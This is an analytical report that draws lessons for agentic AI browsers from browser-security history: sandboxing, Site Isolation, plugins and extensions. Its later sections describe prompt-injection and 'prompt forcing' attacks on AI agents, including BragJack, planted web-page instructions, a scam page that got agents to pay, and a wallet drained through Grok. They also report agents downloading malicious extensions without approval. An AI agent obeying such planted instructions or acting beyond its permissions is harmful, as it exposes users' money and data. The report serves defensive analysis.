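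To estimate how much Chrome's sandbox would help, "The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser" examined 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in one year. Of these, 54 let an attacker run any code they liked, and the sandbox would have limited the damage from 38 of the 54 (70%). Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, the part of Chrome that runs outside the sandbox. More sandboxing would not have helped with most of those 11, because they involved passing bad input to operating system functions that any browser has to use.

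The kernel also avoided handling hostile content directly. To show a website's small icon, it fetched the image but had the sandboxed engine decode it. The kernel got back only a grid of pixels, which could not trigger a bug in the decoder.

Chrome also avoids some permission prompts. When a user uploads a file, the browser kernel displays the window for choosing it, and choosing the file gives the page permission to read it. An agentic browser could use this idea more widely. For example, if a user drags an email into a task, the browser could give the agent access to only that email, without a prompt.

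Google could introduce the sandbox on its own because websites didn't have to change. Earlier research browsers had stronger barriers, but many broke existing sites. One of them, Tahoma, fully isolated a site only if the site published a file listing the addresses that belonged together. Chrome passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, partly because its designers left separating websites from each other for later. An attacker who took over the engine could still steal the cookies of every site the user had signed in to.

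### Site Isolation after Spectre

Chrome ran several copies of its rendering engine, but for ten years one copy could hold pages from different sites. Site Isolation gives each site its own process, a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. A hostile page's process then contains little or no bank data worth stealing.

Google was already developing Site Isolation, which runs each website in its own process, when researchers disclosed Spectre in January 2018. To save time, processors guess which instructions will come next and begin carrying them out early. Spectre uses traces of that work to read memory that a script should not be able to see. It requires no bug in the browser, so browser makers couldn't fix it with an ordinary patch. Vendors of agentic browsers are in a similar position, because they can't remove the underlying language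 model's vulnerability to prompt injection.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) compares three responses to Spectre. Browser makers made the clocks available to scripts less precise, because the attack relied on exact timing, but attackers had many other ways to measure time. Browser makers also changed how JavaScript is compiled to block dangerous patterns, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and still missed variants of the attack. The third response, Site Isolation, keeps other sites' data out of a script's process, because the script may be able to read everything there.

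Once Site Isolation was in place, Google restored scripts' access to precise clocks and removed the compiler changes, so the browser was more useful with the stronger boundary than with the partial defences. Something similar might happen with agents, since a browser that could reliably contain an agent would need to show fewer warnings and block fewer sites.

The change required Google to write almost 450,000 lines of code. Chrome used 9% to 13% more memory, although pages took at most 2.25% longer to begin appearing. Of the bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018, 94 let one site read another's pages, and the design would have limited all 94. Reports of such bugs fell from nine in the six months before the release to two in the six months after.

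According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Site Isolation has covered all sites in desktop Chrome since version 67, released in 2018, but on Android it initially covered only sites that users log in to. Firefox began its own site isolation project in April 2018 and started releasing it in May 2021, according to The Hacker News (2021).

Google limited the protection to preserve compatibility. Pages can still load images from other sites, and bugs sometimes expose the contents of those images. Two parts of the same site, such as mail.example.com and shop.example.com, may share a process even though they have different origins. A stricter division could have disrupted up to 13.4% of page loads.

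### Which defences spread

| Defence | Who had to act | Adoption | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy | Each browser maker | One vendor in 1995, then the others | XSS and CSRF |
| Escaping | Every website | Incomplete after 25 years | Text in any place a programmer missed |
| CSP | Every website, with browser support | About a fifth of sites by 2026 | Injected scripts, where the policy is loose |
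| SameSite by default | One browser maker, then some websites | About two years in Chrome | Requests that begin on the same site |
| Sandboxed engine | One browser maker | From Chrome's first release in 2008 | Theft between sites, and flaws in the kernel |
| Site Isolation | One browser maker | Chrome in 2018, Firefox from 2021 | Some images, and attacks within a site |

Defences that browser makers could add on their own reached users much sooner than those that every website had to configure. Similarly, Report URI found in ten years of data that protections hosting companies can switch on for their customers have spread, while those that need continual attention from a site's own staff have lagged.

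This is encouraging for designs such as SOPGuard and Chrome's origin sets, which a browser can apply to any site, but less so for ceLLMate and SPIDES, which need websites to describe their actions or label their content. Tahoma required much less of websites and remained a research project. But a few companies make the software behind a large share of online shops and forums, and they could perhaps add such labels for everyone who uses it. For example, the software could label reviews as written by customers, because it inserts them into the page itself.

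### Three kinds of plugin

Plugins were separate programs that browsers used for content they could not handle themselves, such as video, games and business software. ActiveX, Java and Flash were among the most widely used, and their makers secured them differently.

Microsoft introduced ActiveX in 1996. It let Internet Explorer download a program from a website and run it with the user's full powers. The main safeguards were a digital signature, which identified the program's author, and a prompt asking the user whether to install it. The signature did not show who would use the program later, and a hostile page could often call an honest company's program after it was installed and exploit its bugs. Barth and colleagues' sample included 15 Internet Explorer flaws that let an attacker run any code, and four of them were in the browser's handling of ActiveX. Agentic browsers have a similar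 weakness, since a user may have good reason to trust the agent's maker but not the pages that influence the agent.

Java programs in web pages ran in a sandbox from the beginning, but the sandbox relied on a large library of trusted code, and a single mistake in that library could let a hostile program escape. In January 2013, while attackers were exploiting an unpatched flaw, the US government's computer emergency team advised people to disable Java in their browsers unless they absolutely needed it. Oracle, which owned Java, fixed 50 flaws in one update the next month. An architectural defence can fail for years if it depends on too much code that attackers can reach, so designers of agentic browsers have reason to keep the code that enforces the browsers' limits small.

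Browsers were slow to sandbox Flash. In 2008, Chrome ran plugins outside its sandbox with all the user's privileges, because existing plugins and websites depended on that access. Flash, for example, could use the camera and microphone and write files to the disk. Chrome had an experimental option to sandbox plugins, but Barth told Tom's Hardware in *Exclusive Interview* that it might break some of their functions. A sandboxed plugin could not update itself, for instance.

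From 2010, Google and Adobe gradually moved Flash into a sandbox in Chrome. The sandbox made attacks harder, but bugs kept appearing, and in December 2015 Adobe fixed nearly 80 in a single update.

Browser makers also made plugins wait for a click, an approach known as click-to-play. Mozilla announced in 2013 that Firefox would do this for most plugins, and Chrome later did much the same with Flash. Click-to-play stopped hidden content from starting an attack as soon as a page loaded. It protected people less when they wanted to watch a video, since they would usually click. The approval prompts in agentic browsers share this weakness, because they appear when the user is trying to get something done.

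### Why HTML5 made withdrawal possible

Google announced in 2013 that it would remove Chrome's Netscape-era plugin interface. It turned the interface off by default in April 2015 and removed it that September, which ended support for Java in Chrome. Flash kept working because it used a newer, sandboxed interface. Microsoft launched Edge without ActiveX in 2015.

In July 2017 Adobe announced the end of Flash, in coordination with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Adobe ended support on December 31, 2020, and less than two weeks later it blocked Flash content from running.

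Browser makers could do this because they had built replacements. HTML5, a set of web standards developed over the preceding decade, let browsers play video and sound, draw animations and run games without a plugin. Related standards covered cameras, microphones and copy-protected films. Websites had a commercial reason to switch because the iPhone never ran Flash. YouTube made HTML5 its default in January 2015. Google said in 2017 that 17% of desktop Chrome users visited a page with Flash on a given day, down from 80% three years earlier.

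By the time Flash ended, most people had little need for plugins. The exceptions were mainly companies with old internal software. Browsers still haven't dropped plugins completely, because Microsoft lets these companies use ActiveX through a special mode in Edge.

Most of what people had used Flash for also survived. Video moved from a program that originally ran outside the browser's sandbox to code that ran inside it, subject to the same-origin policy and updated automatically with the browser. The end of plugins was therefore partly a success for containment, but attacks on browsers continued. Reis and colleagues observed that as the easier targets disappeared, attackers increasingly targeted the rendering engine to steal data across sites.

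### What the missing grammar changes

Agents differ from scripts in a way that seems to support the view that the risks are inherent. Escaping, like the remedy for SQL injection in the NCSC's comparison, relies on code having a formal grammar. Ordinary language has none, and the same sentence can be both information and an instruction. "The meeting has moved to the other office" is a fact, but an agent booking a taxi would also treat it as an instruction about where to send the car.

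The history of XSS makes the missing grammar look more serious. XSS still tops MITRE's list a quarter of a century after Microsoft's engineers described it, even though escaping is an exact remedy. Prompt injection has no such remedy, so a detector for planted instructions is more like Chrome's abandoned XSS Auditor than like escaping.

However, the most successful defences against scripts, such as the same-origin policy, the sandbox and Site Isolation, limit a script's reach whatever it tries to do. They let browsers run scripts from strangers without having to recognise hostile code. A grammar helps a program find code, but it doesn't reveal whether the code is malicious, and no program can work out in advance what every possible script will do. The missing grammar therefore rules out an equivalent of escaping for agents, but not an equivalent of the sandbox.

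This seems the right answer to the claim that deceiving a model must lead to harm, but it doesn't settle how much useful work a sandboxed agent could still do. A script can do useful work while confined to one site because most of what a page needs belongs to that site. If two sites need to exchange data, their programmers can set up a channel in advance. An agent's tasks vary too much for anyone to set up every channel it would need beforehand.

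Barth and colleagues criticised older browsers for combining the user and the web in "a single protection domain". Chrome's designers separated the part that reads strangers' pages from the part that acts for the user. An agent both reads those pages and acts for the user, so an agentic browser partly undoes the separation that protected users after 2008.

CaMeL and the defences based on it restore some of that separation, but this is harder than it was for Chrome's icons. The kernel could accept a grid of pixels because pixels could at worst display a misleading picture. But a plan often needs an address or a price from the page, and a false one, like the forged delivery address, can do harm even if code controls where it goes.

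### Whether anything could replace the agent

Plugins had specific functions that web standards developers could list and rebuild one at a time. People use agentic browsers partly for tasks they can't list in advance. Any replacement with the same general usefulness would be another general agent, with the same security problem.

For individual tasks, Trail of Bits suggests splitting an agent's broad powers into small tools that each work with one service, such as Gmail. A mail tool could let the agent draft a reply without letting it change the account's settings or open another site. If most of what people wanted from agents turned out to be a few dozen common tasks, vendors could build tools for those and gradually restrict agents' ability to click freely in logged-in accounts. Flash was phased out in a similar way, with HTML5 taking over its work before browser makers removed it.

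Trail of Bits admits that this might require dozens of tools and would leave the agent less able to cope with new or uncommon services. People may most want a general agent for those services, because filling in an awkward form on an unfamiliar site is a job they would like to hand over. A large mail provider or airline has good reason to support a safe tool for its customers, but a parish council's booking form probably won't get one.

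## What browser extensions show

Browser extensions are small programs that people add to a browser to block advertisements, translate text or fill in passwords. They are a closer precedent for agents than scripts or plugins are, because an extension works for the user and not for the page. It can read and change pages on many sites, including sites where the user is signed in. The same is largely true of agents, and one of them, Claude in Chrome, is itself an extension.

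A malicious page may exploit a benign extension's powers, or the extension itself may be malicious. Chrome's designers concentrated on defending against malicious pages and largely succeeded. Malicious extensions are still a serious problem, and in 2026 researchers used them to take over agents.

### How Chrome divided extensions

Firefox's early extensions had all the user's privileges. They could read or write any file and start other programs, so a page that exploited a bug in an extension could do the same. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Felt and colleagues, 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than full privileges. But 76% used more powerful programming interfaces than their work required, which made it hard to reduce their privileges.

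They proposed a new system, and Google adopted it for Chrome. (Barth also worked on Chrome's sandbox.) It has three parts, which are easiest to follow with an extension that defines any word the user double-clicks:

- **Least privilege.** The developer lists the permissions the extension needs in a file called the manifest. The dictionary might need access only to the site that supplies its definitions. An attacker who takes over the extension gets those permissions and can't request more.
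- **Privilege separation.** The extension consists of two programs in separate processes. The content script reads and changes the page but can do little else except send messages. The core holds the permissions and doesn't touch pages directly. In the dictionary, the content script sends the word to the core, which fetches the definition.
- **Isolation.** The content script and the page's own scripts run in "isolated worlds". Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, explains that each program can change the page and see the others' changes, but they cannot exchange JavaScript references, the links through which one program could reach another's functions and data.

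Firefox's older system also lacked barriers between extensions. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a malicious extension could exploit this to use the powers of a legitimate one. Safari had copied Chrome's design by 2012 and Firefox switched to a similar system in 2017, so the design spread from one company to the others, as the same-origin policy had.

### A review of 100 extensions

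In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) checked how well the design worked in practice. They tested the 50 most popular extensions in Chrome's official directory in June 2011 and 50 others chosen at random. They used each extension while recording its network traffic, fed it malicious data, and read its source code to find places where outside text could run as code. They then built attacks to confirm each flaw.

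"An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture" reviewed 100 extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. In 27 extensions, an attacker could take over the core, the part that holds most of the extension's privileges. The popular extensions did no better than the others.

| Protection | What it should prevent | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated worlds | A page taking over the content script | Only 3 of 100 extensions had a flaw in the content script |
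| Privilege separation | A hijacked content script using the core's powers | It would have worked fully in 62% of the 61 extensions examined for this |
| Permissions | A hijacked core reaching everything in the browser | In 15 of 27 extensions, the attacker could not have reached every website |

Isolated worlds worked so well because they made a common mistake less dangerous. Developers often insert outside text into a page without removing any code it contains. When a content script does this, the code runs with the website's powers, not the extension's. Six extensions had this bug in their content scripts, which endangered only the websites. The extension's core has no such protection, and the same mistake caused 20 of the 50 vulnerabilities there. Developers were probably no more careful with content scripts, but the platform limited the damage.

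Privilege separation was less effective because developers often undid it. In 38% of the 61 extensions, a hijacked content script could have sent messages that made the core use some of its permissions for the attacker. In four extensions, the attacker could have used all of the core's permissions. Agent designs such as CaMeL could have the same weakness, because they also separate the part that reads untrusted text from the part that acts. This separation protects the user only if the part that acts checks what it receives.

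Permissions limited the damage in 15 of the 27 worst cases. The other 12 extensions had access to all websites, so an attacker who took over the core could have read and changed any page the user opened. The vulnerable extensions requested dangerous permissions no more often than the rest, although Carlini and colleagues had expected careless developers to request too many. This suggests that people without security training can list the permissions a fixed job needs, but an agent's job changes with every request.

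### Why Google made the rules compulsory

The original design focused on hostile websites and did little about insecure networks. Of the 50 vulnerabilities in extension cores, 44 came from scripts or data that the extension fetched over an unencrypted connection, where someone on the same public Wi-Fi could alter them.

Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws to the 32 developers they could reach. By February 2012, 19 had fixed them and seven had acknowledged them but not finished fixing them. Two of the extensions still not fully fixed were Google's. Several developers had meanwhile introduced new vulnerabilities.

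A rule for all extensions looked much more effective. Carlini and colleagues calculated that banning unencrypted scripts and code written directly into an extension's pages would prevent 47 of the 50 core vulnerabilities. The ban would have required changes to 80% of the extensions but permanently broken none. Partly because of the study, Google adopted a slightly stricter policy and, from Chrome 18 onwards, made it compulsory for extensions that used new features. That policy would have removed all 50 vulnerabilities but permanently broken two extensions.

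Thirty-one of the 100 extensions had a flaw because the developer had skipped one of two simple, optional precautions. This is probably the best evidence from extensions for a shared rule. When a platform makes such precautions compulsory, its users no longer depend on each developer to choose them. Vendors of agentic browsers have more security expertise than a hobbyist who writes an extension, but they too can leave useful protections optional, as Perplexity and 1Password did.

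### Attacks the barriers did not cover

Of the flaws in the study, the one most like prompt injection was in the Google Voice extension, which turned telephone numbers on websites into links. When the user clicked a link, the extension showed a confirmation box before placing the call. But the box appeared inside the page, and the extension could not distinguish the user's clicks from clicks generated by the page. A hostile page could therefore generate both clicks and place a call from the user's account.

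The attacker did not need to run code in the extension, because the page only had to make the extension use a power it was supposed to have. Isolated worlds did nothing to prevent this. Asking the user to confirm the action in a window that web pages can't control would have helped, and agents need the same kind of window if a confirmation is to show what the user wants.

Other attacks bypassed the content script. An extension called Speeddial listed recently closed pages and got their titles directly from the browser. Any code in a title would run with the core's permissions. The reviewers found five vulnerabilities of this kind. Strangers can write more of what a browser handles than the visible page, and Anthropic's early tests of its Chrome extension similarly included instructions hidden in tab titles.

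### What Manifest V3 changed

Manifest V3 is the current version of Chrome's rules for extensions. Google opened it to developers in January 2021 and finished switching off the previous version in 2025.

Google now requires developers to put all of an extension's code in the package they submit to the Chrome Web Store. Under the old rules, an extension could pass Google's review and then download different code from its developer's server. The new rule makes this deception harder, but reviewers can still miss harmful code in an update.

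Another change concerns network requests. An ad blocker used to receive each request the browser was about to make and decide whether to stop it. With the newer interface, declarativeNetRequest, the extension gives the browser a list of rules to apply, so the extension no longer has to see every request. Ad blocker developers objected that fixed rules can do less than a program that decides case by case, and the full version of uBlock Origin, a popular blocker, no longer runs in Chrome. Gaining some of the added safety therefore meant restricting a legitimate use.

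Under Manifest V3, an extension can still request permission to read and change every page, and many useful ones need it. With that permission, the extension's content script can read an email or a bank balance and send it to the developer. Chrome also offers a narrower permission that covers only the current tab, and only after the user clicks the extension. That would suit an agent that summarises articles, but not one that has to compare prices at several shops.

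### Theft by popular extensions

In December 2025, the security company OX Security identified two extensions that copied people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025). One had more than 600,000 users and carried Google's "Featured" badge, and the other had more than 300,000 users. Every 30 minutes, they sent the conversations and the addresses of all open Chrome tabs to a server the attackers controlled.

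Urban VPN, advertised as a privacy tool, had a 4.7-star rating in the Chrome Web Store. G DATA (2026), a German security company, found that one version collected users' conversations with eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even when the VPN was not connected. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, August 2026) describes Chrome and Edge extensions that disabled security controls, inserted malicious code and stole saved logins.

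Chrome had already stopped running extensions built to the old rules when these reports appeared, so Manifest V3 evidently did not solve the problem. The user counts measure how many people were exposed, but the number whose data attackers misused may be much smaller.

Carlini and colleagues deliberately left malicious extensions out of their study and wrote that preventing them requires "completely different tactics", such as warnings, scans of the store and ratings. The badge and the stars suggest how unreliable those tactics can be. Even a careful choice at installation may not protect the user later. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen attackers hijack or buy legitimate extensions and send malicious updates to existing users.

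Agents may also spread such extensions. Microsoft describes attackers who imitated AI-assistant extensions because many office workers give these tools broad access to pages for convenience. Some agentic browsers downloaded the imitations without the user's approval.

### BragJack

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks in which one installed extension could take over AI assistants in five products that run on Chromium: Gemini Live in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

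The Hacker News describes the shared design as a "brain" and a "body". The brain is the model on the company's servers. The body is the part inside the user's browser that can view the screen, open files or click. The body accepts commands only from a particular trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome's assistant.

Extensions can change web pages, but they are not supposed to control the part of the browser that carries out the assistant's actions. Weizman's extension used two common permissions, one for changing pages and the other for declarativeNetRequest, to put its own code into the trusted page that controlled the assistant. The browser then carried out that code's commands as if they came from the vendor, because nothing isolated the page from ordinary extensions.

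Unit 42's account of the Chrome case shows that the error was narrow. Chrome deliberately lets extensions alter the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, where the site has no special powers. In the Gemini panel, Chrome gave the same site access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone, but extensions could still alter it. A malicious extension could therefore use that access if the user did nothing more than open the panel.

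| Product | What the extension could do | Public record of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read local files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | CVE-2026-0628, fixed in January 2026 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files and browsing history, take screenshots | Bounty paid, no CVE |
| Edge | Control the agent | CVE-2026-55945, fixed in July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | Bounty paid, no CVE |
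| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | Bounty paid, no CVE |

Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that Google and Microsoft released patches and the other vendors awarded bounties. A bounty shows that a vendor took the report seriously, but not that it fixed the flaw. According to The Hacker News, the claims about Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account.

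Nobody has reported criminals using BragJack, and an attacker would first have to get an extension installed. That is probably not a large obstacle, since the two chat-stealing extensions were installed 900,000 times in total.

In BragJack, the extension sends instructions to the model through the channel reserved for the user or the vendor. Weizman calls this "prompt forcing". It differs from prompt injection, in which the model treats a page's text as instructions. Training a model to ignore planted text would not help, since the model is supposed to follow instructions from the user's or vendor's channel.

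### A shared flaw and separate repairs

BragJack is evidence that agentic browsers share a security problem. Weizman used the same idea against products from five companies, and Trent blames a shared lack of isolation between extensions and privileged agents. As long as the most capable models run on companies' servers, the browser will need some way to accept commands from outside, and attackers will try to exploit it.

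But an agent can take instructions from a server without letting every extension alter them. Chrome has long stopped extensions from changing its settings pages and the Chrome Web Store, for this kind of reason. A browser maker can protect the page that sends its agent instructions in the same way. The damage also depended on what each vendor allowed its assistant to do. Comet's hijacked assistant could read the user's files, while Opera Neon's could not. In Chrome, the extension could not control an agent, perhaps because Google fixed the flaw a few weeks before it launched auto browse.

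Each product needed its own repairs. Unit 42 reported the Chrome flaw on October 23, 2025, and Google fixed it about ten weeks later. Edge received the same Chromium fix in its first stable update of 2026, according to Windows Report's *New Microsoft Edge Update Addresses Major Security Issue* (2026), but Microsoft still had to fix another flaw in Edge in July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55945* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue, describes it as a timing error that could disclose information and rates it 4.2 out of 10, while the Chrome flaw scored 8.8. So patching the code that both browsers share did not protect an assistant that Microsoft had connected in its own way.

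An add-on vendor has less control than a browser maker. Anthropic cannot stop other extensions from altering claude.ai in Chrome, because Google decides what extensions may do there. In the flaw LayerX found in May, the attacking extension needed no special permissions. Anthropic could still accept sensitive commands only from its own extension's pages, which Chrome keeps other extensions from entering, and not from claude.ai. That would presumably make directing the agent from a web page less convenient.

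In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a related flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Anthropic's desktop agent. An extension that controlled claude.ai could give the desktop agent orders in the user's name and approve the agent's permission requests. In the demonstration, the agent ran a harmless program outside the browser. The agent could be on another computer signed in to the same Claude account, so a malicious extension on a home computer might reach an office machine.

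Anthropic acknowledged the report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by about the end of October. Weizman argues that this leaves the underlying design in place, because Claude Cowork sessions and another Claude feature also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. Forever Security sells products for this problem, and Weizman has so far published a demonstration only for Dispatch. Still, being signed in to a website does not seem to be enough evidence that the user ordered a command on their computer.

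### Why a deceived agent is harder to confine

Chrome's extension design succeeded against the attack it was meant to stop. In 2011, a hostile page could seldom take over an extension's content script, even though most developers were not security experts. That success is no reason to expect the same result for agents, because taking over an extension usually requires exploiting a programming error, whereas a page only has to deceive an agent into misusing its existing permissions.

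A deceived agent resembles a malicious extension more than a buggy one because it stays within its permissions while acting for someone other than the user. Chrome's extension platform has no good defence against this except narrow permissions. The record of malicious extensions weakens the case for giving an agent permanent access to every site and relying on its maker's reputation.

Agents do have an advantage over extensions, because the vendor controls the browser code that carries out an agent's decisions. A web page that deceives the agent gives the attacker control over some of those decisions, but not over that code. The developer of a malicious extension writes all of its code, including any checks it makes on itself. The vendor could also set new permissions for each task an agent performs, whereas an extension usually keeps the ones it received at installation.

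## How much harm has occurred and how much risk is acceptable

Nearly all the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers. In 2026 several teams also found strangers' instructions on live websites, but none of them identified anyone who had lost money or data through an injection into an agentic browser. How reassuring that is depends partly on what it would mean to fix the problem. People in this debate use at least three standards, often without saying which:

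1. No attack succeeds.
2. The agent is no riskier than a careful person browsing without one.
3. The remaining risk is low enough that the benefits, together with any compensation for victims, outweigh it.

### Who assumes which standard

Critics of the category tend to assume that a defense must stop every attack. Willison, commenting on Google's tests of injection filters, called even a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless". Zenity similarly treats each way around a block as evidence that the problem remains. This standard is reasonable for a single boundary in code, such as a ban on opening local files, because programmers can aim for no exceptions. It is too strict for a whole product, since even Chrome without an agent would fail it.

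The Washington researchers come closest to the second standard. Roesner told the University of Washington that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose someone to an attack, whereas people can now "safely visit just about any website". On this view, an agentic browser isn't ready as long as it makes such visits dangerous again. OpenAI seems to have a similar aim, since it hopes people will trust an agent as they would a security-aware colleague.

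In practice, vendors rely on the third. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Releasing agents anyway makes sense only if the vendor thinks they are worth the remaining risk. The NCSC leaves that judgement to individual organisations. It tells them to expect some risk that no product can fully remove, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

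The third standard gives different results for different people. Someone who finds typing painful may gain much more from an agent than someone who saves two minutes on a flight booking. The standard also tends to leave out people who never chose the product. An inbox contains other people's emails, and if planted text makes the agent forward them, the senders lose their privacy and get nothing in return.

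### Instructions planted on public pages

The largest count of prompt injections on web pages so far is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found more through two search services that index internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

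| Purpose | Injections | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Make an AI system produce random numbers or endless text |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | Make an AI visitor reveal itself |
| No clear purpose | 2,632 | Replace the system's task with another |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Obtain praise, citations or good reviews |
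| Extracting secrets | 13 | Reveal the system's own instructions or hidden data |

Some injections appear in more than one row. Most of the injections targeted programs that collect web pages in bulk, and many came from site owners who didn't want their work collected. Of the 13 meant to extract secrets, nine targeted only the instructions that an AI system's operator had given it.

Few of these injections would have worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that the models followed injected instructions at most 8% of the time. The highest rates came from smaller models given the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

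About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that the browser never displays, such as comments in the code. A vendor could avoid many of these by giving the model only what a person can see. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that only two of the seven products in the Washington tests, Atlas and Claude for Chrome, read hidden page elements.

But the count probably misses the most dangerous attacks. A search for stock phrases won't find an injection that reads like ordinary office correspondence, and a public archive contains no private email or calendar invitations, where several of Zenity's attacks began.

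Google searched the same archive and published similar findings in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to improve a business's standing with AI assistants, and a site that tried to trap agents on a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and attackers did not seem to be using the methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could amount to very few pages. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work.

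### Demonstrations, attempts and victims

Some of the planted text is clearly criminal. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a scam page for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. It knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling a working ad checker.

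*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a fake site for a programming tool. The site contained hidden instructions for visiting agents to buy a $3 licence, which was supposedly needed to fix an error. Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and tested it in a sandbox with 26 models, four of which made the payment.

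The cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, so Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the wallet before. The page also offered human visitors the same ways to pay, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that the attacker had deceived an agent.

Incident databases can record such attempts as losses. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, says the campaigns Zscaler found resulted in "financial losses", but Zscaler identified no victim. Another AI-written entry, OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*, classifies Zenity's conference demonstration as harm that had already happened. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries would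 therefore overestimate the number of victims.

At least one attack on other AI agents appears to have caused a real loss. According to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), someone used a Morse code message on X to make two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. An AI wrote this entry too, but outsiders can check the transfer it describes on a public blockchain. The attacker seems to have addressed the agents directly, and no browser was involved. The case suggests that thieves will manipulate a model that controls money, but it doesn't show how often they succeed against browsers.

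### Why the lack of known victims settles little

A victim may never learn what happened. The agent works in the user's session, so a shop or mail service records its actions as ordinary requests from a signed-in customer. A victim who finds a strange order may suspect a stolen password, and may notice nothing if the agent only copied their mail.

Suppose attackers had robbed 100 people this way, and each victim had a 1% chance of discovering the cause and reporting it publicly. The chance that nobody would report it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 victims, it would be almost zero. Under these illustrative assumptions, a lack of public reports is fairly good evidence against a huge wave of thefts but hardly any evidence against a small one.

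The lack of reported harm isn't evidence of hidden victims. Criminals may still prefer ordinary phishing because it also works on the many people who don't use agents. The public record also can't show how well the defences work, because nobody has published how many competent attacks agentic browsers encounter.

### How agents compare with people who fall for scams

OpenAI's comparison of injection to scams fits the second standard, since people without agents get cheated too. Kohlbrenner partly agrees. He told the University of Washington that these are "the same attacks you would do against a human, but tailored for machines", but that agents still fall for some that people would not. For example, hidden text can't deceive a person who never sees it.

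Agents can also fall for scams aimed at people. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes tests of AI browsers on a fake Walmart shop, a real phishing site that imitated the bank Wells Fargo, and a fake captcha that hid an injection. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, says the browsers failed. The shop and the phishing site needed no planted instructions, so even a model that ignored every injection might still give a password to the wrong site.

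Models were better at rejecting a fake site when they could compare it with the real one. In Zscaler's second test, 26 models had to decide which sites were trustworthy sources for DeBank, a cryptocurrency service. None accepted the fake site when they were also given the real one. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake alongside other web sources, and another accepted it when it was the only page provided. A browser could keep a list of banks' genuine addresses and check it every time, which even careful people forget to do.

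Scale is the largest difference. Guardio warns that an attacker who breaks one model could compromise millions of users at once. That is an upper limit, because people give their agents different tasks and run different versions.

A vendor can also repair every copy at once, so the total harm depends heavily on how quickly it does so. Suppose an injection reaches 10,000 agents a day and deceives half of them, while a phishing email reaches 10,000 people a day and deceives 1%. If the vendor repairs the model after two days, the injection will have claimed 10,000 victims, and the phishing email would need 100 days to claim as many. If the repair takes 93 days, as Perplexity's first block on local files did, the injection will have claimed 465,000 victims and the email 9,300 in that time.

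This calculation assumes that the vendor learns of the attack, but a theft that nobody notices can continue indefinitely. It also assumes that the repair works, which is doubtful for filters, given Comet's record.

Nobody seems to have tested the second standard directly. Researchers would have to give people and agents the same errands on the same mix of honest and hostile sites, then compare the losses. Attack success rates can't replace that test because they don't include the mistakes people make on their own.

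### Advice to users and companies

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now because models can't provide the guarantees that limits in code can, and because people don't reliably pay attention to warnings. Kohlbrenner extends the advice to "relatively savvy" users, but he is talking about agents in browsers that hold the user's credentials. His reasoning is much weaker for an agent that summarises public pages in a browser with no logins.

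In December 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner told companies to block AI browsers. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes it as saying that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Gartner's report, whose title ends with "for Now", recommends the block until companies can manage the risks adequately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*.

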